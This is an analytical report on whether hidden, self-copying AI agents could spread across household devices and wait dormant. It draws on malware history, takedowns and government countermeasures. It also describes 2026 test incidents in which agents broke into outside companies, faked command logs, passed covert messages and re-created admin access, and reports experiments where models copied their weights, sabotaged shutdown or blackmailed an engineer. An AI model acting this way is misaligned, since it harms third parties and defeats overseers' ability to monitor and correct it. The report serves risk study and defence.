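On any of these figures, the network has about as much computing capacity as a few dozen data-centre chips. Renting 40 H100s, at an assumed $3 an hour each, would cost about $86,000 a month. A large criminal group could afford that, and the H100s would give answers much faster than the network. The reason to hijack two million TV boxes instead would be that no company can cut off the service.

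Such a network suits work that divides into many small, independent pieces. At 52,000 tokens per second, it could write 15 million 300-token scam messages a day. It could also make slow attempts to break into many poorly defended computers at once. It is bad at work in which each step depends on the one before. A problem that takes a million tokens of continuous reasoning would occupy one group for a month, and the other groups could do little to speed it up except try different approaches.

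The network also could not train a competitive model. A training run that occupies 100,000 H100s for a month would take 40 of them about 200 years, and boxes in different homes exchange data far more slowly than chips in one building. Running a leading company's model would be impractical too. Nolan reports that some of these models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, such a model would fill about 2,500 gigabytes, or more than 800 boxes that each contributed 3 gigabytes. If every box took as long as in the experiment, the group would need over two minutes for each token.

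Computing power of this kind would do little to help hidden copies cause a catastrophe. It makes almost no difference to a biological attack, which needs only a few running copies. An attack on infrastructure could be launched from many of the boxes, but a 26-billion-parameter model running at this speed would plan poorly, so the plans would probably have to come from elsewhere. By 2035 cheap devices will be faster, and a model small enough to run on them may be as capable as today's best models. That would make a hidden network considerably more dangerous, although anyone with an ordinary computer could then run the same model.

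### How fast the network could grow

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. Growing from one device to two million takes 21 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 1,000 devices | Time to reach 2 million devices | Growth stops if the average infection lasts less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 30 days | 63 days | 4.3 days |
| 5 days | 50 days | 105 days | 7.2 days |
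| 7 days | 70 days | 147 days | 10.1 days |

These times assume that the worm never runs short of vulnerable devices and that nobody removes any copies. The last column shows what removal would have to achieve if every copy kept making new ones at the same rate.

The early growth would be easy to miss. With a doubling time of three days, the network has only about 1,000 devices after a month, but a million more join in the last three days before it reaches two million. Each device has to receive a model file, or part of one, that may be several gigabytes. 华尔街见闻 mentions that internet providers could notice these transfers. Uploads would be the better sign, because a TV box routinely downloads gigabytes of video but rarely uploads that much. Hintze also expects the covert spread of a current model to be easy to detect because of the computing it requires.

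Rapid doubling also leaves the model few tokens for each takeover. In three days, a group of 15 boxes writes about 101,000 tokens. To double in that time, it has to take over and set up another 15 boxes, using about 6,700 tokens on each. Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds of queries per target, and an agent working on an unfamiliar device could use up 6,700 tokens on a few error messages. Handling several requests at once would ease this limit somewhat. Otherwise, most copies would have to reuse scripts that earlier ones had written, and the network would spread much like an ordinary worm, with the model needed only for new kinds of device.

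To stop the growth, defenders must ensure that an infected device infects, on average, fewer than one other before somebody cleans it or switches it off. The table shows how hard that would be through removal alone, since few people would notice a problem with a TV box within four days. Making devices harder to break into is more promising, and Britain has already banned weak default passwords on them. If such measures halved the rate at which copies infected new devices, every time in the table would double. Zhou and Freeman favour such protection but do not expect it to be enough. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to "also prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

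A network of this design would break down especially quickly while it waited, because a group stops working when it loses any one of its 15 pieces. Suppose households unplug, reset or replace 5% of the boxes each month. After six months, 74% of the boxes remain, but only 1% of the original groups are complete. The surviving boxes could form new groups and restore about 98,000 copies, but they would have to find one another using either a stored list, which defenders could capture, or a lot of new traffic.

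An operator who keeps the network silent also gives up its computing power while he waits. If he runs the model, the boxes heat up. Saxton's board warmed from 54 to 68 degrees while running a far smaller model.

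## What ordinary malware shows about hiding and removal

For about twenty years, spies and criminals have hidden ordinary malware on other people's machines, sometimes for months or years at a time. The known cases give some idea of how long a hidden network of AI agents could last, but they leave out any malware that nobody found.

### Intrusions that lasted months or years

The closest precedent for a large dormant network is the SolarWinds compromise. Russian intelligence officers hid a backdoor, a secret way into a computer, in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. Customers began receiving the update in late March 2020, and the backdoor reached about 18,000 organisations in the almost nine months before the security firm FireEye exposed it on 13 December. The intruders went further into the networks of only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, and the backdoor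 went unused at most of the others.

FireEye found the backdoor because the intruders had used it to break into FireEye itself, where staff noticed that somebody had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account. That discovery exposed the whole network. Within days, FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy took over the web address that gave the copies their instructions and used it to switch many of them off. But this did not close the other ways in that the intruders had already added at the organisations they cared about most.

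Smaller operations can last much longer. In February 2024 US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state, had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Its victims included communications, energy, transport and water companies, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. At a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, the intruders stayed for more than 300 days. The group left very little software of its own on its victims' machines, and its access did not spread by itself. Nobody has reported an order to attack, so the case is good evidence about hiding and waiting but not about launching an attack after a long wait.

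The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built Stuxnet, a self-copying worm, to damage centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian nuclear site. Somebody uploaded an early version to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, but researchers did not recognise it until 2013, long after it had stopped spreading. Versions released from June 2009 copied themselves far more aggressively and reached about 100,000 computers. A Belarusian security firm discovered them in June 2010, after a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. Stuxnet attacked only when it found the particular equipment used at Natanz, so on almost all the machines it reached, it never launched its attack. Its builders had set this condition in advance, so it needed no order from outside.

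### What dwell-time figures leave out

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the security firm Mandiant in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days, and intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400. Mandiant (2026) links the rise in the overall median to intruders who stay longer, often on equipment that security software doesn't monitor, such as routers.

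The 14-day figure is a poor guide to how long a patient intruder could hide. Criminals who encrypt a victim's files reveal themselves when they demand a ransom, so their dwell times mostly reflect how fast they work. The espionage figure is more relevant to this scenario because spies want to remain in a network undetected.

Even that figure is probably too low, because it leaves out undiscovered intrusions. Suppose spies break into 100 companies on the same day, and investigators find 40 of the intrusions within a year, 20 of them within four months. The published median would be four months, although the other 60 intrusions lasted more than a year. Missing records can make this worse. Kutscher notes that organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so after a 400-day intrusion they may be unable to tell how it began or how far it reached.

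These figures also describe single intrusions, whereas in the scenario many must last at once. If the chance of discovery is the same every day and the median is 122 days, one intrusion has a 35% chance of lasting six months, but the chance that ten separate intrusions all last that long is about one in 33,000. If so many cases go undiscovered that the true median is two years, the chance for ten intrusions rises to 18%, but the chance for 100 is about one in 35 million.

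Discovering one copy does not necessarily expose the rest, though it did with SolarWinds, where the copies were alike and a security firm discovered the malware. An operator who uses household devices also has better odds of avoiding discovery, because hardly anyone checks those devices for malware.

### Emotet and the limits of a takedown

Defenders usually target a botnet's control servers, because a few hundred servers are easier to reach than a million infected computers. Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins and became a service that criminal groups used to install their own malware on other people's machines. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), it ran on several hundred servers around the world. In January 2021, police from several countries took control of them from the inside.

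According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, investigators then identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to be infected. They replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with their own file, which the infected computers downloaded as a routine update and which cut them off from the criminals. On 25 April a mass uninstall removed Emotet from those computers. The police had put a file on a huge number of computers, waited three months and had it act everywhere on the same day, which is very like what the operator in this scenario wants to do. Delayed, simultaneous activation is evidently technically manageable without AI.

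Emotet returned within seven months of the uninstall. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, installed new copies on computers it already controlled. People who had the program and a business partner could start again without relying on hidden surviving copies. Police had arrested two people in Ukraine, but that was not enough to end the business. Researchers who tracked the new botnet thought it was small at first.

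The file that police used to remove Emotet did not remove other malware that criminals had installed through it. The US Justice Department stresses that the operation did not extend to the owners' own data. Such limits protect people from police searches of their computers, but they mean that a computer can still have other malware on it after Emotet is gone.

### Conficker and copies that nobody could command

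Conficker is a better guide to how long abandoned copies last. The worm appeared in November 2008, and in January 2009 it was on an estimated 9 to 15 million Windows computers. A coalition of companies and researchers then blocked the web addresses where it was supposed to collect instructions. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later.

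At the start of 2011 the coalition had counted more than five million infected machines. The two counts may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that the worm was losing 3% to 4% of its machines a month. At that rate, about four fifths of the copies would survive a six-month wait.

Asghari and colleagues suggest that Conficker lasted partly because it no longer received orders, and some internet providers did not think a harmless worm was worth the cost of cleaning up. According to The Register (2015), they found no evidence that national clean-up programmes, including those of Australia, Germany and Ireland, had helped. Differences between countries had more to do with technological development and the use of unlicensed software. About 284,000 of the infected machines also carried GameOver Zeus, another botnet that the authorities had shut down, so many of the machines still infected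 were probably computers that nobody looked after.

A dormant AI network would give the owners of infected computers as little reason to act as Conficker did, as long as they didn't know what it was. But Conficker's surviving copies were of little use to its operators, who could no longer send them orders. A dormant network needs both its copies and a way to wake them, and it is much easier for defenders to block the way of waking them than to remove the copies.

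Some botnets try to avoid this weakness by having infected devices pass instructions to one another. Mozi used this design, and a significant share of its devices were still active nearly two years after its takedown. That supports Zhou and Freeman's worry about populations with no central point to switch off, though Mozi's remaining devices kept spreading the malware, so researchers could see them.

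### Kimwolf and the supply of insecure devices

Zhou and Freeman based their estimate of a hidden network's computing power on Kimwolf, a botnet of TV boxes. Kimwolf's operators and the defenders working against it responded to each other within weeks. Defenders disrupted the botnet's controls twice in December 2025. By February 2026, Unit 42, part of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, had found a new version with backup ways of reaching its operators.

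Repairing the weakness through which Kimwolf spread did it more lasting damage. The weakness lay in services that rent out home internet connections, and the security firm Synthient published an account of it on 2 January 2026. Dozens of those services repaired it, and Kimwolf broke into much smaller pieces, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). But the vulnerable TV boxes were still in people's homes, and in a March article Krebs on Security (2026) reported that several other botnets had copied Kimwolf's method and were competing for them.

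On 19 March the United States seized domains and servers that controlled Kimwolf and three other botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. The four botnets had together infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Krebs on Security reports that the main suspects in the Kimwolf case were a 22-year-old Canadian and a 15-year-old in Germany. If that is right, individuals can take over millions of household devices without AI or the resources of a state.

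Some devices are compromised before anyone buys them, so there is no flaw to repair. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, deliberately put a backdoor on more than 1.3 million TV boxes and sold access to criminals. In October 2026 Google and its partners took down the botnet's controls and those of its criminal customers. They expect this to cut off at least 10 million more devices.

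Cutting an infected device off from the criminals who control it doesn't remove the malware. According to NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, the Shadowserver Foundation has redirected nearly 3 million devices in another TV-box botnet, BADBOX 2.0, so that they contact its servers instead of the criminals'. The devices stay harmless only while somebody keeps those servers running and nobody else finds a way in.

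### How easy a stored or running AI copy is to find

Ordinary malware is small compared with AI models. The version of Kimwolf that Unit 42 analysed is about 1.7 megabytes, while the largest model in Palisade's experiment is roughly 70,000 times that size. Copying Kimwolf to 10,000 machines would move 17 gigabytes of data in total, compared with about 1.2 million gigabytes for that model. Even a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, is more than 2,000 times as large as Kimwolf.

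A model's size also rules out some of the best hiding places. Kutscher explains that BRICKSTORM is hard to investigate because it sits on network equipment where ordinary security tools can't run, but that equipment has very little storage, so a model wouldn't fit there. An operator could hide a small conventional program on the equipment and bring in a model only when needed, but the model's arrival would give defenders a late chance to notice the intrusion.

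A stored model is easy to find once defenders know what to look for. Open-weight models are public, so a security firm could search every customer's machines for exact copies. An altered copy would be harder to recognise, but it would still be a very large file with no obvious owner. Such searches work badly at companies that use the same model themselves, so those companies are good places for defenders to start keeping an inventory.

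A running copy is easier to notice than a dormant one because it uses computing power that the machine's owner wants. The closest equivalent in ordinary malware is cryptojacking, which uses a victim's processor to produce cryptocurrency. Victims may notice slow machines or high bills. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for a data-centre GPU, a copy that kept two GPUs busy for six months would use about $26,000 of computing, which a company renting them would probably question. A copy that ran for a few minutes a day would cost about $90 over the same period. That could easily pass as normal use, but the copy could do much less watching or thinking.

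Relying on an order to wake makes a dormant AI vulnerable in the same way as ordinary malware, because some program on the machine has to check for the order. Such checks led defenders to the systems that controlled the SolarWinds, Emotet and Kimwolf malware. Whoever takes over the source of the orders may also be able to tell every copy to delete itself. Setting a date or condition in advance removes the need for an order, as it did for Stuxnet, but the operator can't then change the plan.

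In all these respects an AI copy is harder to hide than the malware it would replace.

### What the ability to adapt could add

But an AI agent might recover from setbacks that stop ordinary malware. Kimwolf shrank when companies repaired one weakness, and its operators or their rivals had to find new devices or new methods. An agent could look for another way in by itself, as Guan and colleagues' worm did when it worked out different attacks for different machines. It could also study each organisation after waking. In the SolarWinds case, human intruders did this by hand at the 100 or so companies that interested them, and that labour is probably one reason the other backdoors went unused.

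An agent's ability to adapt helps it before and after dormancy, but not while it is stored, because the stored file never changes. Over six months, defenders get many chances to examine that file.

Some malware already uses AI in a limited way. Kutscher describes two programs, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query a language model while they run, which helps them avoid detection. A third, QUIETVAULT, looks for AI tools the victim has installed and uses them to search for valuable files. Malware can therefore get some help from AI without carrying a model itself. Even so, Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and it attributed most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

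### AI on the defenders' side

AI can also find and repair the flaws that let intruders in. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a competition between automated systems. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. AI models have since become much better at this work.

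Kutscher reports that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw, on average, an estimated seven days before the software's maker releases a fix. Faster fixes would help. If makers use AI to find flaws before they sell their software, attackers will have fewer to exploit. But attackers can run the same tools, and they need only one flaw that defenders have missed or not yet dealt with.

Getting patches installed has often been a bigger problem than writing them. In October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Conficker would exploit. The worm appeared a month later and still infected millions of computers. Many cheap TV boxes never receive updates. AI could help companies test and install patches faster, but it can't make the owner of an abandoned device accept one, and it doesn't help when the manufacturer is responsible for the malware.

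A repair also does nothing about copies that are already inside. Tools that read logs and examine unfamiliar programs would be more useful against those. Human analysts have time to investigate only a fraction of the alerts they receive, and a dormant network depends on people ignoring small oddities. If an AI system could examine every oddity cheaply and compare cases across thousands of organisations, a copy that a technician would otherwise have deleted without reporting it could expose the rest.

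This would probably widen the security gap between well-run organisations and everyone else. Copies would become harder to hide in banks, cloud companies and large utilities, but less so in small firms and households. That would mostly reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the organisations that improve fastest own most of the GPUs. Small water and power companies are a worrying exception, as the Littleton case suggests.

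### What governments could do about a dispersed AI

If takedowns failed and the copies became active, governments would need other options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three. Vermeer assumes an AI that has spread worldwide or is about to, threatens an imminent catastrophe, and can function without people to maintain its hardware. He considers only measures that the United States could take quickly, alone and with worldwide effect, so he leaves out cutting power to particular data centres and isolating particular networks.

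The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that might disable computers and power grids below. Each explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A building's metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold, so the computers inside a data centre might survive while the public lost electricity. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

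Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hard to complete. One method is to make the companies that carry most long-distance traffic stop announcing routes for data, but many of those companies are outside the United States. Another is to disable the servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them American. Other computers keep copies of the servers' information, so most look-ups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI might not need look-ups.

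The physical alternative is to disconnect undersea cables and the exchanges where networks meet. There are more than 600 active or planned cables and more than 1,000 exchanges. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private connections would remain. Any of these methods would also interrupt finance, public safety and the control of infrastructure. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

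Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some could spread quickly and use up the computing power it needs, while others could hunt for its copies and delete them. Vermeer considers this relatively more likely to work, but it is speculative. To defeat the rogue AI, a hunting program might need so much independence that people could no longer control it. Welchia, a worm that appeared in August 2003, is a modest precedent. It removed another worm, Blaster, and installed the patch for the flaw Blaster had used, but its own traffic clogged many of the networks it was meant to help.

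Most of these measures would work even less well against dormant copies. An internet shutdown would keep copies from receiving an order to wake but not from waking on a date set in advance, and the copies would still be there when service returned. Programs that use up computing power don't affect a file that isn't running. Hunting programs could find stored copies, and so could ordinary security software once somebody knew what to look for.

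But a government that discovered the copies before they became active would have time to prepare, as the police did with Emotet, and would have much less reason to consider anything so drastic. Vermeer's pessimism therefore applies mainly to a very capable AI that is already active. He recommends planning with other countries in advance, because coordinated local measures are likely to work better than a global measure the United States takes alone.

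Governments would also need to know who or what was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing senior US officials responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to identify who was responsible. If dormant copies became active during a dispute between nuclear powers, blaming the wrong party could do more harm than the copies themselves. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on prevention, including better protection for model weights. Protecting weights would help keep a secret model from escaping, but it wouldn't stop people from misusing a model whose weights are already public.

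### Which parts of the scenario already exist without AI

| Case | Did it copy itself? | Scale | Time before discovery | Did dormant copies become active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | No, a supplier's update carried it | About 18,000 organisations | Almost 9 months | Yes, at a small minority |
| Volt Typhoon | No | Unknown | At least 5 years in some networks | None reported |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 versions | Yes | About 100,000 computers | About a year | Yes, on finding its target |
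| Conficker | Yes | 9 to 15 million computers | Very short | Defenders blocked most orders |

Stuxnet came closest to the complete scenario. It copied itself, stayed hidden for about a year, did nothing on almost every machine it reached, and became active under a condition its builders had chosen. It did this more than fifteen years ago, without AI. But it needed the resources of at least one state, and its builders had to study a single target in great detail. An AI agent that could study many different sites this closely by itself would remove one of the main limits on this kind of attack.

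None of these cases combined Conficker's rapid, large-scale self-copying with Volt Typhoon's secrecy. Conficker reached millions of computers and attracted attention almost at once, while Volt Typhoon's intruders, who stayed for years, chose their targets and moved carefully. Large botnets have lasted mainly on devices that nobody monitors, which are poorly suited to running a capable model. AI might eventually weaken the trade-off between spreading quickly and staying hidden by making fewer mistakes as it spreads, but the size of the models currently makes it worse.

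## Whether AI models have spread or hidden without being told to

Researchers ordered the agents in the 2026 replication experiments to spread, so the results are almost no evidence of what a model would do without such orders. The loss-of-control version of the scenario depends on that behavior. A series of accidents the same year is better evidence, because models entered real computer systems that their testers had not meant them to touch and had the chance to do more there than finish a test.

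### Break-ins during tests in 2026

Companies often test a model's hacking ability by hiding a piece of text, called a flag, on a computer and telling the model to break in and retrieve it. They usually switch off the filters that block hacking requests, to measure everything the model can do. In 2026, five organisations disclosed that models had attacked outsiders during such tests.

| Tester | Instructions to the models | Concealment from people | Copy of the model left behind | How the incident came to light |
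|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Solve a hacking task using one particular flaw | Rare and weak | None described | Hugging Face noticed the break-in, and an OpenAI alert followed |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | The setting is a simulation without internet access | None found | None reported | Anthropic searched its old test records |
| Meta | Not public | Not public | Not public | Press report, which Meta confirmed |
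| Google | Not public | Not public | Not public | Google knew by July, and a newspaper reported it in September |
| AISI | Solve a hacking task, with internet access available | Yes | None described | An alert about unusual network traffic |

OpenAI's case was by far the largest. From 7 July the company ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry by METR staff and the safety group Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had discovered they could leave one another messages on a server that supplied software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company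 that hosts AI models and datasets. By 13 July the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI, and had taken passwords and some private data. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened because Irregular, a firm that builds hacking tests, had left a connection to the internet open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour, and used stolen credentials to get further into a security firm's systems. An unreleased research model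 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic later found the fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task.

Irregular also ran the tests at Meta and Google. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw at another company. A source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model also changed that company's internal systems. NPR (2026) reports that Meta would not give more details. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press report that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords or using ones it found in public. Google said that Gemini stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

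AISI, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access so that its agents could download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs in late July. Agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of them, comprising nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it.

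### What the agents were trying to do

In all the cases with a detailed account, the agents were trying to finish the test. Many of OpenAI's tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags by cheating. But they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not earned, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader in fact checked only the flag, and the attack gained them nothing.

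Anthropic at first blamed its incidents mostly on the faulty setup, because Claude had reason to think that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from several points in its run and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as reckless and the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

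Milder versions happen outside tests. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and removed a stranger from the list.

An agent like these might copy itself without any wish to survive, because extra copies would help with a hard task. Some of OpenAI's agents had already begun to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. This seems the most plausible way for unprompted replication to begin, since it requires only a difficult task, plenty of time and a way out of the agent's environment. Dormancy is harder to explain this way, because an agent whose test ends within days gains nothing from a copy that wakes six months later, unless it cares about something beyond the test.

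### How much the agents hid

OpenAI's agents put a lot of work into deceiving software. They developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such faked entries in about 7% of the records they examined, though all the examples they noticed were small trials aimed at the imaginary grader. The agents also reasoned often about getting past automated security checks, but seldom about hiding from people. A few gave malicious changes dull, misleading labels. Several considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

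The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read most of them. They did not catch it lying, but they say they are not confident that they would have.

The AISI case is clearer evidence of concealment from people. When somebody warned in public that the agent's code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It had used an anonymity network to get around restrictions on the site, and that traffic triggered the alert that exposed it. So a model can hide what it has done without being told to, but this one did so clumsily, and AISI stopped it within an hour of the alert. To hide a copy for months, a model would have to avoid such mistakes the whole time.

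OpenAI's agents also caused visible disruption when their traffic crashed the package server on 4 July. Even so, OpenAI understood what was happening only after an alert on 19 July, almost ten weeks after one agent left the first message for others on 12 May. One of OpenAI's teams had seen some of the messages in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

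Outsiders were no quicker to notice. The two companies that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed Claude's intrusions. Willison describes other OpenAI agents that spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, starting in May. Researchers outside the company found them in September, and the Wikimedia Foundation found similar activity on its own sites in October. AI agents with very little skill at hiding have therefore already gone unnoticed for months in places where nobody was looking.

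### What the agents left behind

Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of the first three incidents. OpenAI's August summary mentions no attempt by its agents to take their own weights, although on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. This is mildly reassuring, but the cluster ran virtual machines for tests and may not have held any weights, so the agents may never have had the chance to take them.

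Notes, accounts and keys lasted longer than the agents. When OpenAI repaired its package server in early July, it erased the agents' messages without understanding what they were. New agents had set up another message board by 8 July, though no hidden copy had survived to rebuild it. But OpenAI points out that the research model had been in training while the first board existed, and it found that unauthorised messages between agents became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The new agents may therefore have learned the habit during training.

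Eleven days later, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI says that agents that could do this did not need to keep their own program running on the server. During the clean-up, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Similarly, at AISI, one agent left public instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

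These notes and keys are the closest things to dormancy and reactivation in the 2026 incidents, although no agent lay dormant. A note and a key take up a few kilobytes and use no power, so they are much harder to spot than a 100-gigabyte model, and any capable agent that finds them can carry on the work. But this only works if somebody keeps sending new agents to the same place. Once OpenAI stopped the tests and changed the keys, no new agents came to pick up the notes.

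The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, worries about places where new agents would keep arriving. He argues that a message becomes a worm if it changes an agent's behaviour and the agent passes it on. Such messages could spread by email or in shared documents between people's personal assistants, including OpenClaw agents, without any part of the model being copied. They would also have to persuade each new agent, and some of OpenAI's agents read the board, decided that the attack was wrong and left.

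### Tests of self-preservation

Laboratory tests have examined more directly whether models try to avoid being replaced or shut down. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave several models a goal and let them find a memo saying their developers would replace them. Some tried to copy what looked like their own weights to another server. OpenAI's o1 did so in about 2% of the runs in which it found such a memo. In 2025 Palisade Research warned models, partway through a series of maths problems, that the computer was about to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers instructed it to allow the shutdown.

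Critics reply that these settings are contrived. Developers do not normally leave a model's weights next to a memo about replacing it, and a model trained on a great deal of science fiction may continue the scenario as if it were a story. The models may also have resisted shutdown because it was unclear which instruction mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test in 2025 and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered with shutdown after being explicitly told not to.

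Contrived tests can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model recognises them. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer. It did so in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only about 7% of the runs where it said it was in a test. Such comparisons call for caution, because a model's statements about whether its surroundings are real can be unreliable, as in the Mythos 5 case.

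The accidents of 2026 weaken the objection that the scenarios are contrived, since nobody designed them to tempt a model. Impossible tasks, long running times and open internet access came together by mistake more than once. But the accidents also support the critics' main point, because in the cases with detailed accounts, models with real access to the outside world broke into companies but, as far as anyone has reported, did not try to save themselves.

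Some of OpenAI's agents did the opposite and volunteered for trials that would probably ruin their own task or end their run, so that the group could learn about the grader. One agent got a message to go ahead only if it would "accept permadeath". Another promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours, and gave in after a third agent pressed it to keep its word. Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose. When Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out, some mistook the errors for a fault in the service and decided to wait.

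This behaviour is somewhat worrying, because a dormant network needs agents that will give up their own immediate success for a later, shared aim. These agents did so without being trained to, as far as outsiders know. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, which may explain much of the behaviour.

In October 2026, Apollo Research found that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without being prompted, about how its actions during training will affect the models that come after it (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

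A model could have a reason to leave a hidden copy for next year only if its goals extended beyond its current task, for example to how its successors behave. GLM-5.3 tried to influence the future through its answers in training, but this involved no copying. The finding removes one reason to think that a model would never wait, but it doesn't show that any model would choose to hide.

### A low risk that depends on limited ability

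In October 2026 METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim is right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

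A model that is safe only because it lacks the skill to cause harm has to be judged again with every release, whereas one that is not inclined to cause harm can stay safe as it becomes more skilled. Claude improved so fast at setting up another model on captured servers that a reassuring judgement about July 2026 is weak evidence about 2030, and weaker evidence about 2035.

There is some evidence that newer models are also less inclined to cause harm. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Each time they did, the newer models first said that the setting was simulated, so nobody knows how they would act on the real internet.

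Monitoring has improved less evenly. Anthropic's live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But another Anthropic monitor, which checks a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and a model inclined to leave a hidden copy of itself might pass the same tests.

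### When a person gives the order

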